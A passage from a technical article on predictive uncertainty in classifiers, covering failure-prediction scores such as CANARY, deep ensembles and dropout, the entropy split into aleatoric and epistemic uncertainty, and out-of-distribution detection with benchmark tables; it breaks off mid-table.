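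Shin and Kim chose these steps by comparing alternatives. When they used the distance alone, measuring it within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised its AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with MSP, because MSP already contained most of the added information. But on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, measuring across all classes made the combined score worse than MSP alone for ViT-B/16.

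Removing the 512 directions seems to matter less than the explanation suggests. Shin and Kim varied the number of directions they removed, including removing none, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. They attribute this to the combination with MSP, which makes the class information in those directions redundant. Removing them mainly saves storage.

CANARY was tested on five classifiers in 77 shifted settings each. Seventy-five of these settings were artificial corruptions, made from 15 kinds at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The main measure was e-AURC, which adjusts the area under the risk-coverage curve for accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and setting. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest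 loss was 0.0002.

The average gains were small. The table gives AUROC for each classifier.

| Classifier | MSP, ordinary images | MSP, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
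| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

In 1,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, CANARY puts about nine more pairs in the right order than MSP does for EfficientNet-B4, and about one more for ViT-B/16. The largest gain in the five classifiers' main results was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. The count of 382 sounds more impressive than these figures, partly because 375 of the 385 settings repeat the same 15 corruptions at different strengths and on different classifiers.

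The gains were larger where MSP ranked ordinary images less well. This also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in how their developers had fine-tuned them. The version with the better MSP ranking gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42. The second version was also slightly more accurate, so higher accuracy does not guarantee a better MSP ranking.

The benefit nearly disappeared in several tests. On ObjectNet, a separate dataset of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the AUROC of ViT-B/16 stayed at 0.8217. With ViT-L/16, a larger version, the method did slightly worse than MSP in 11 of 77 settings. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse in 14 of 75, and the average rose only from 0.7871 to 0.7882. A rival method, fDBD, reached 0.7996 on that classifier but fell as much as 0.066 below MSP in some of the main tests.

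CANARY's main strength is that it rarely does harm, since a weight close to 1 makes it almost the same as MSP. It can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, as Shin and Kim acknowledge.

### What to try first

MSP is the sensible starting point because it needs no extra model and no training data. Testing it requires a labelled sample that was not used in training and that resembles the cases the model will be used on. The same sample can be used to compare margin and entropy without extra computation. Energy needs the logits themselves, which some commercial services don't return.

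It is best to compare scores at the coverage the system will use. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores for rejecting doubtful regions of street scenes. The score with the higher AUROC (0.842 against 0.838) left slightly more failures among the 90% of regions it kept (24.7% against 24.5%). Part of the discrepancy may come from weighting, because the AUROC pooled all regions while the failure rates weighted each image equally.

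If the threshold is set by weighing the harm of errors against the harm of abstentions, the next step is to fit temperature or Platt scaling on one part of the labelled sample and check it on the rest. The check needs enough cases near the threshold. If the model is right on 80% of such cases, the accuracy measured on 400 of them will usually fall between 76% and 84%. Someone who reads the threshold directly off the risk-coverage curve can skip Platt scaling, since it doesn't change the curve.

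CANARY is worth testing if MSP ranks errors poorly and the developer has access to the model's features and its labelled training set. For the two classifiers in the table whose MSP already had an AUROC above 0.875 on ordinary images, the gain was only about 0.001. Shin and Kim report that for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, storing the ViT-B/16 features takes about 0.6 gigabytes and each query takes about 50 microseconds longer.

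None of these fits uses shifted data, so measuring how much the score deteriorates in harder conditions requires a separate labelled sample from those conditions, such as night-time images or scans from a new hospital. For inputs without a natural limit, a simple range check before the classifier runs can stop the faulty sensor's reading of 10,000 from producing a confident answer.

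## Comparing several models trained on the same data

A classifier's confidence comes from the one function that training happened to produce. Other functions may fit the same data equally well but give different answers for a new case. Suppose two networks classify almost every digit in the training data correctly, but one classifies a new, smudged digit as a 1 and the other as a 7. The training data then aren't enough to determine what the digit is, at least for networks of this kind. Either network alone might have 99% confidence in its answer, so the problem is only visible when someone compares the two.

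### Three ways to get several predictions

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using deep ensembles to measure uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five networks are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Five networks take five times the computation and storage of one.

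*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and passing each input through the network many times. Each pass drops different values, so the outputs vary. Training takes no more computation than usual, but 100 passes take about 100 times the computation of one. The dropout rate affects both how well the network learns and how much its outputs vary, so it's hard to adjust one without changing the other.

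A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The developer chooses a *prior*, which describes plausible weights before any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The ideal prediction averages the outputs for all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, variational inference, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. It then draws perhaps 100 sets of weights for each prediction and averages the outputs. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that come closer to the true posterior, but it takes much more computation.

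According to Gillis and Trappenberg, networks trained from different starting points tend to reach quite different solutions, while dropout and variational inference mostly produce small variations on a single solution. If that solution is wrong about an unfamiliar input, its close variants are likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. It combines the uncertainty within each model and the disagreement between models. The logarithms below are base 2, so entropy is in bits and a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit.

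Let p_m(c) be the probability that model m gives to class c, and let p̄(c) be the average of these over M models. The total entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) log p̄(c).

The second form replaces the first p̄(c) with the average it stands for. Since log p̄(c) equals log p_m(c) − log [p_m(c)/p̄(c)], this becomes

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) log [p_m(c)/p̄(c)].

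The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models. The second is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of model, which measures how much knowing which model to use would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. It is zero only when all the models give the same probabilities. Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

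Two pairs of models can have the same average prediction for very different reasons.

| | Both models give 50/50 | One gives 99/1, the other 1/99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system should abstain in both cases, because the most probable class has a probability of only 0.5. The split helps the operator decide what to do next.

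If both models give 50/50, the case may be inherently ambiguous. The operator should then look for more information about the case, such as the rest of the postcode, or make a decision that accepts even odds, rather than collect more training data.

If one model gives an outcome a 99% probability and another gives it 1%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the data don't support treating the 50% average as a real frequency. The operator should pass the case to someone who can find the answer and check whether the input differs from the training data. Adding similar cases with known answers to the training data may then resolve the disagreement.

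However, models can agree on 50/50 even when a case isn't ambiguous. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that a network's output often drifts towards a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. With two equally common classes, that guess is 50/50 for every network in the ensemble, so the mutual information is zero even though the models lack relevant data. Asking whether people also find the case ambiguous is therefore a useful check.

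When models predict a number, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose one model predicts a temperature of 18 degrees and another predicts 22, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1 and the variance between the two predictions is 4, so the total is 5, and most of it comes from the disagreement between the models.

### What the benchmarks found

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which measured how accuracy and calibration changed as the test data moved further from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the standard demonstration that ensembles' performance declines least under such shifts, and report that Monte Carlo dropout generally did worse. They also cite later work in which ensembles had a smaller advantage once the individual networks were properly calibrated.

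Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *probly*, a paper that introduces a software package of the same name. On ImageNet, they compared 23 methods with an ordinary single network, and they ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. The deep ensembles had ten networks. For each prediction, dropout used 100 passes and the Bayesian network used 100 weight samples.

To test abstention, the researchers ranked test images by total uncertainty and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all abstention rates. To test detection of unfamiliar images, they calculated the AUROC of the epistemic part of the uncertainty. They reported separate results for "near" images, which resemble the known classes, and "far" images, such as close-ups of textures.

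The table includes one less familiar method, the *credal wrapper*. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network in a deep ensemble gives to each class. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of all the probability distributions within those limits.

| Method | ImageNet: abstention | ImageNet: near / far | CIFAR-10: abstention | CIFAR-10: near / far |
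|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 / 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 / 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 / 0.894 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 / 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 / 0.835 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 / 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 / 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 / 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 / 0.952 |

No method was best at both tasks on ImageNet. The deep ensemble had the highest abstention score, the credal wrapper was best on far images, and a related credal method was best on near images, with a score of 0.806. On CIFAR-10, the credal wrapper tied for first on abstention and near images and led on far images.

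The credal wrapper reuses the deep ensemble's trained networks, so a developer can use both methods. A developer who has trained ten networks can use their total entropy to decide when to abstain and the credal wrapper's score to flag unfamiliar inputs.

It is less clear whether ten networks are worth the extra training time. An ensemble took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single network, and its abstention score was only 0.008 higher. Some of that gain may come from better answers rather than better warnings, since averaging several networks often improves accuracy and the score depends on both. The methods that take less time to train did not match the ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the single network or about the same in every column, although the researchers tested only one dropout rate, 50%.

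The measure of disagreement also matters. Hofman and colleagues repeated the detection test with an epistemic score that is zero whenever all the predictions have the same top class. With unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for the CIFAR-10 ensemble and from 0.84 to 0.61 for dropout. This score discards useful information, because the networks may agree on the top class but give it quite different probabilities.

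The benchmark gives only weak support for collecting labels where the models disagree most. On one synthetic dataset, a deep ensemble averaged 78% accuracy as its training set grew when it chose new cases by mutual information, and 86% when it chose them by total entropy. A single network trained on randomly chosen cases averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 84% with either method, compared with 79% for the single network with random choices.

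Disagreement between models can also miss a gradual change. Hofman and colleagues ran ten decision trees on a simulated stream of loan applications, updating the trees after each one. A sudden change in the mix of applicants caused a small, brief rise in disagreement, but a gradual change had little effect. If only the rule for approving loans changes, disagreement can't change until the models train on the new decisions.

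### When the models share a mistake

An ensemble's most serious weakness is that its members can all be wrong in the same way. For example, networks that have learned to rely on the background of a photograph may all classify a cow on a beach as a seagull, with high confidence and almost no disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement does not directly compare a new input with the training inputs. Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently.

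Disagreement between models becomes a less reliable sign of unfamiliar data as the models share more. Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble whose members shared every layer except the last. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among the members detected unfamiliar images no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). Ensembles of large models raise a similar problem, because developers often adapt one pretrained model several times instead of training each member from scratch. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), members made this way tend to reach similar solutions, so they lack the variety an ensemble needs.

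Language models used as judges show how little a new random seed can add. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges built from the same base model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, which is lower but still well above zero. (Sampling several answers from one language model is a separate method, since all the answers come from the same weights.)

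Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because the vote also included weaker models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often missed it.

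Disagreement can still be useful when models share training. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared a single network with an ensemble of three for outlining brain tumours on scans. When the researchers artificially degraded the scans, the ensemble's disagreement rose while the single network's confidence did not change. This evidence is limited to one held-out set and synthetic damage, and the disagreement stayed small in absolute terms. The ten networks of the ImageNet ensemble in *probly* all started from the same pretrained weights, yet the ensemble detected images far from the training data better than the single network did, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.779.

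Operators can measure how often the models in an ensemble make the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines *average wrong agreement* as the share of comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. Five models form ten pairs, so three labelled cases give 30 comparisons. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 12 of these, the average wrong agreement is 0.4. If the value is high on cases like those the ensemble handles in use, agreement between its models is weak evidence that an answer is right, and the ensemble may need models with different architectures or training data.

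### Disputes about the two kinds of uncertainty

Several recent papers question whether the entropy split separates inherent ambiguity from missing knowledge. The dispute is partly about definitions. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes that a user can sometimes clarify an ambiguous question. This is similar to how the rest of the postcode can settle an ambiguous digit. The paper also describes a 2024 method for language models that generates several clarifications of a question and compares the answers. That method labels the mutual information between clarification and answer as aleatoric and the remaining average entropy as epistemic, which reverses the usual labels. Both labellings can make sense, because the 2024 method varies the question while an ensemble varies the model.

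Another objection is that more data may not remove the disagreement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires a different source of information. For example, if every cow in the training population stands on grass, another million photographs from that population won't show whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass, but a few photographs of cows on beaches could. An operator who finds high disagreement should therefore ask what kind of data is missing before collecting more.

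Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information can stay low when models give vague but different predictions. For example, if one model gives 60/40 and another gives 40/60, they favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.03 bits because each is already uncertain. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data are substantially ambiguous. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) raises the concern that measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models get larger, even when the training data remain inadequate.

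Researchers have proposed several fixes. *An Isotropic Approach* uses the variance of each class's probability across models, which avoids some of mutual information's theoretical flaws. It doesn't change the 60/40 example much, since the variance between the models is still only 4% of the total. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) defines both kinds of uncertainty more clearly by deriving them from the loss expected under a model's own predictions, and both can be calculated without labels. But comparing this expected loss with reality generally requires information that only an all-knowing observer would have.

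*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a model to predict epistemic uncertainty, using avoidable prediction errors, and aleatoric uncertainty, using persistent disagreement between human labellers. On five benchmarks, this made the two estimates much less correlated without reducing predictive performance. However, the training data must contain evidence of ambiguity, such as several people's labels for the same case.

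These disputes about how to divide uncertainty matter less for deciding whether to answer, which depends on the total probability of error, than for deciding whether to collect more data or accept ambiguity. Anyone who uses the division for the second decision needs better evidence that it is right. One way to get that evidence is to have several people label a sample of cases, then check whether the models' average entropy is high on the cases where people disagree.

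## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Unlike ensembles, many detectors compare the input directly with the training inputs. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Papers call this share FPR@95, but *miss rate* is a simpler name. Researchers also report AUROC, with unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases.

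The table lists the main kinds of detector. They all need a held-out sample of familiar inputs to set the threshold, but no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

| Detector | What the developer fits | What the threshold applies to | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | The centre of each class and the spread around the centres | Distance to the nearest centre | Training inputs with class labels |
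| Nearest neighbours | Nothing, but the developer stores the training features | Distance to the kth-nearest stored input | Training inputs without labels |
| Logit scores | Nothing | MSP, highest logit or energy | None |
| Density model | A generative model of the inputs | Density of the input under the model | Training inputs without labels |

### Measuring distance in feature space

In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed comparing the features of a new input with those of the training inputs using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how the features normally vary together. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

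1. Compute the features φ(x) of every training input, and average them within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from each input's features and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the results. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. All classes share it.
3. For a new input x, compute the squared distance to each class mean, d²(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
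4. Take the smallest of these distances and flag the input if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose there is one class and two features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 |
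| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean as (2, 2) in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is almost five times as large. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of familiar inputs have a squared distance below 6.0, so a detector with that cutoff accepts (2, 2) and flags (1, −1). Neither value in (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but one feature is rarely this far above average when the other is equally far below it.

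The Gaussian assumption often fails. Müller and Hein found that in some classifiers the length of the feature vector varies far more than it would under a Gaussian. Inputs with short vectors then get small distances whether or not they resemble the training data. For example, an all-black image often passes as familiar because it barely activates the network and so has a short vector. Müller and Hein therefore divide every feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, this lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made little difference, or slightly raised the miss rate, for a few classifiers whose vector lengths already fit the Gaussian assumption.

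Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid the Gaussian assumption. If the training features form a ring, the point in the middle has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training input lies near it. A nearest-neighbour detector can flag this point because its nearest stored neighbours are all some distance away. CANARY uses a similar distance to find wrong answers. Nearest-neighbour detectors need storage and search time, and their average miss rate in Müller and Hein's comparison was higher, at 48.9%.

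Logit scores such as MSP and energy need the least computation of any detectors, and their average miss rates are 52.7% and 53.0%. The last layer computes the logits from the features, so any difference in the features that this layer discards can't affect these scores. Even so, they sometimes do better than distances. For a ResNet-50 trained with a different loss, the miss rate was 54% with MSP and 96% with the Mahalanobis distance, while for an ordinary ResNet-50 it was 72% with MSP and 50% with the plain Mahalanobis distance. A developer therefore has to test detectors on the actual classifier, since results may differ even between classifiers with the same architecture.

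Developers who can retrain the classifier can also shape its features so that distances between them are more informative. Several methods that do this need only one pass through one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate them near the top for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Why a generative model can favour unfamiliar images

A seemingly more direct approach uses a density model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. Inputs that get a low density, or *likelihood*, are flagged as unfamiliar. This can fail because deep generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the images they trained on, as Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018. For example, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists a diffusion model whose likelihood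 separates CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.091. This means that the house number gets the higher likelihood in about 91 of 100 random pairs.

A model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to training images even if it describes the training distribution perfectly. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that in the training images these values are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of 0 (medium grey) and a variance of 1. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. For a typical training image, the sum is about 3,072, so the log density is about the constant minus 1,536. For an unfamiliar image with lower contrast, whose values have a variance of 0.25, the sum is about 768, so the log density is about the constant minus 384. Every such low-contrast image is likely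 to have a higher density than every training image.

In a standard normal distribution over images with 3,072 values each, a plain grey image with every value at 0 has the highest density, but the distribution would almost never produce one. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region around the grey image has a tiny volume. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the centre. Researchers call this region the *typical set*.

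Real generative models can also fail because they learn patterns so general that unfamiliar images share them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added noise to close-ups of textures and had a diffusion model trained on ImageNet reconstruct them. The model had never trained on such images but often reconstructed them accurately, so its reconstruction error did not reveal that they were unfamiliar.

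Researchers responded with scores that don't rely on likelihood alone. A likelihood ratio compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model to cancel out general image statistics. A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. DoSE (density of states estimation) computes several statistics from the model and checks how common an input's values are. Barkley and colleagues collected the following AUROC scores for models trained on CIFAR-10 from earlier papers. Those papers used different generative models, so small differences between scores mean little.

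| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.521 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.571 |

The typicality test and DoSE largely solve the problem of detecting images of house numbers, but no score does much better than guessing on CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to the training data.

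Li and colleagues argue that better density models won't fix this. Detection depends on how much more probable an input is under the other distribution than under the training distribution, and a model of the training data gives only one of those two probabilities. In their example, familiar values come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.92. Typicality also requires a choice of statistic. The plain grey image looks very unusual by its sum of squares but ordinary by its average brightness.

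### Near and far cases

Unfamiliar inputs are *near OOD* if they resemble the familiar classes and *far OOD* if they are clearly different. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the OpenOOD benchmark uses two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far-OOD datasets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

Inputs far from the training data are easier to detect because they differ from it in more ways. Suppose a detector uses 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar inputs then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An unfamiliar input that is five standard deviations off in one feature adds only 25 to the expected distance, which is less than the ordinary variation, so the AUROC is about 0.65. If the developer knew which feature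 to watch, the AUROC would be close to 1. An input that is equally far off in 50 features adds 1,250, so the detector almost always flags it.

The table shows AUROC scores for one ImageNet classifier from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026). ViM is a score that combines features with logits.

| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
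| Energy | 0.770 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.974 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.963 |
| ViM | 0.765 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.993 |

Results depend more on the test set than on the score. All four scores are within 0.02 of each other on SSB-hard, and each does about 0.2 better on iNaturalist. The division into near and far test sets is rough, however, since energy and ViM do slightly better on NINCO than on Textures. Results on small images also vary with the test set. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, treated CIFAR-10 as familiar. It scored 0.918 on CIFAR-100 and 1.000 on handwritten digits.

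A harder near set comes from ImageNet's own validation set, where Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found 655 images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, and the lowest miss rate was 64.4%. Adding models that match images with text brought it no lower than 51%. These images are hard partly because each one had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. They also went through the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't benefit from differences in that process.

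### The claim that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think such failures happen mainly because the scores measure the wrong thing, rather than because they are weak. A detector is supposed to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. A detector that uses either score can therefore be wrong about whether the input comes from a different distribution.

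In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, the network needs only features that dogs may share, such as fur. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Other scores computed only from these features would not help much, because they would be identical for any two inputs with identical features.

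To estimate the best a detector could do with a given set of features, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar images. An ordinary detector has only familiar images to learn from. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The oracle's result is still a useful estimate of the limit.

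Ordinary detectors also perform much worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar input, as in the example with 1,000 features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no one can choose the best directions in advance without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

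Logit scores mark some familiar images as unfamiliar and miss many unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to assign low confidence to any single label. Logit scores distinguished these familiar photographs from the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about familiar images. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar inputs, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

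Li and colleagues report that the usual improvements help only partly. With the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector did worse. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a sample of unfamiliar images, improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy under input shift. Adding an "other" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in it. A network with cups and skyscrapers as its "other" class detected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its known classes, porcupines.

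Their argument against ensembles is less convincing. They reason that with unlimited data from the familiar classes, all plausible models would converge and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But that layer used fixed features, so enough data could determine its weights. When whole networks are trained, more data from P need not determine their predictions in a region where P produces no inputs, as Zhao's proof about two worlds showed. Separately trained networks could therefore continue to disagree there. Consistent with this, Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet ensemble detected images far from the training data better than a single network did.

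### What broadly pretrained models change

The dog experiment depends on features from a network that learned to distinguish only three classes. A model trained on a wide range of images has probably learned to distinguish cats from dogs, even if the classification task doesn't require it.

Barkley and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels. They left the models unchanged and computed a single mean and covariance matrix from the features of unlabelled familiar images. The Mahalanobis distance then gave the AUROC scores below, where ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

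| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Even the small model did far better on CIFAR-100 than the best of the generative scores listed earlier, which reached 0.571. The researchers also tried a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors was 0.093 when the features came from the small model and 0.005 when they came from the large one. With the large model, the quality of the features matters more than the method used to measure distance.

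The approach also works on text. CLINC150 is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some that the assistant does not support. The same distance detected the unsupported requests with an AUROC of 0.791 using features from BERT, an older language model, and 0.903 using features from the newer Qwen3-4B. A language model computes these features before it starts writing, so the system can reject a request without generating any of the answer.

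These results make Li and colleagues' critique less important in practice, but they are consistent with its reasoning. The detector still measures whether features are unusual, and it does better because the features now capture more of the relevant differences. DINOv3 was probably trained on many images like the "unfamiliar" ones, so a large distance shows that an input differs from the developer's reference sample, not that it is new to the model. For most users, the difference from the reference sample is more useful to know about. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, and found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply when the pretraining data came from the same larger collection as the test images.

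Another reply is that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents arose because the model had trained on memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. But even in 19 corrected settings, a linear classifier that had seen the unfamiliar class scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector that hadn't seen it consistently matched that performance.

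Detectors remain weakest on inputs that closely resemble the training data. The 64.4% miss rate on the mislabelled ImageNet images came from the largest DINOv3 model, with a version of the Mahalanobis distance. Developers of classifiers with only a few classes should still consider measuring distance in the features of a broadly pretrained model, although this means running a second network. They should then test the detector on the closest look-alikes available, such as non-European traffic signs for a model trained on European ones, because a detector that scores well on textures or handwritten digits may miss these closer cases.

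## Why an unfamiliar input and a wrong prediction are different things

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many wrong predictions, because models also make mistakes on familiar inputs, and it would flag many correct ones. Suppose a classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and none of its training photographs contain ink. It receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of which include a pen mark that a doctor drew beside the lesion. It mislabels 5% of the unmarked photographs and 30% of the marked ones. A detector that flagged all the marked photographs and no others would catch 30 wrong predictions, miss 45, and flag 70 correct ones.

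| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A typical harmless mole, labelled benign (855 cases like this) | An early cancer that looks like a harmless mole, labelled benign (45) |
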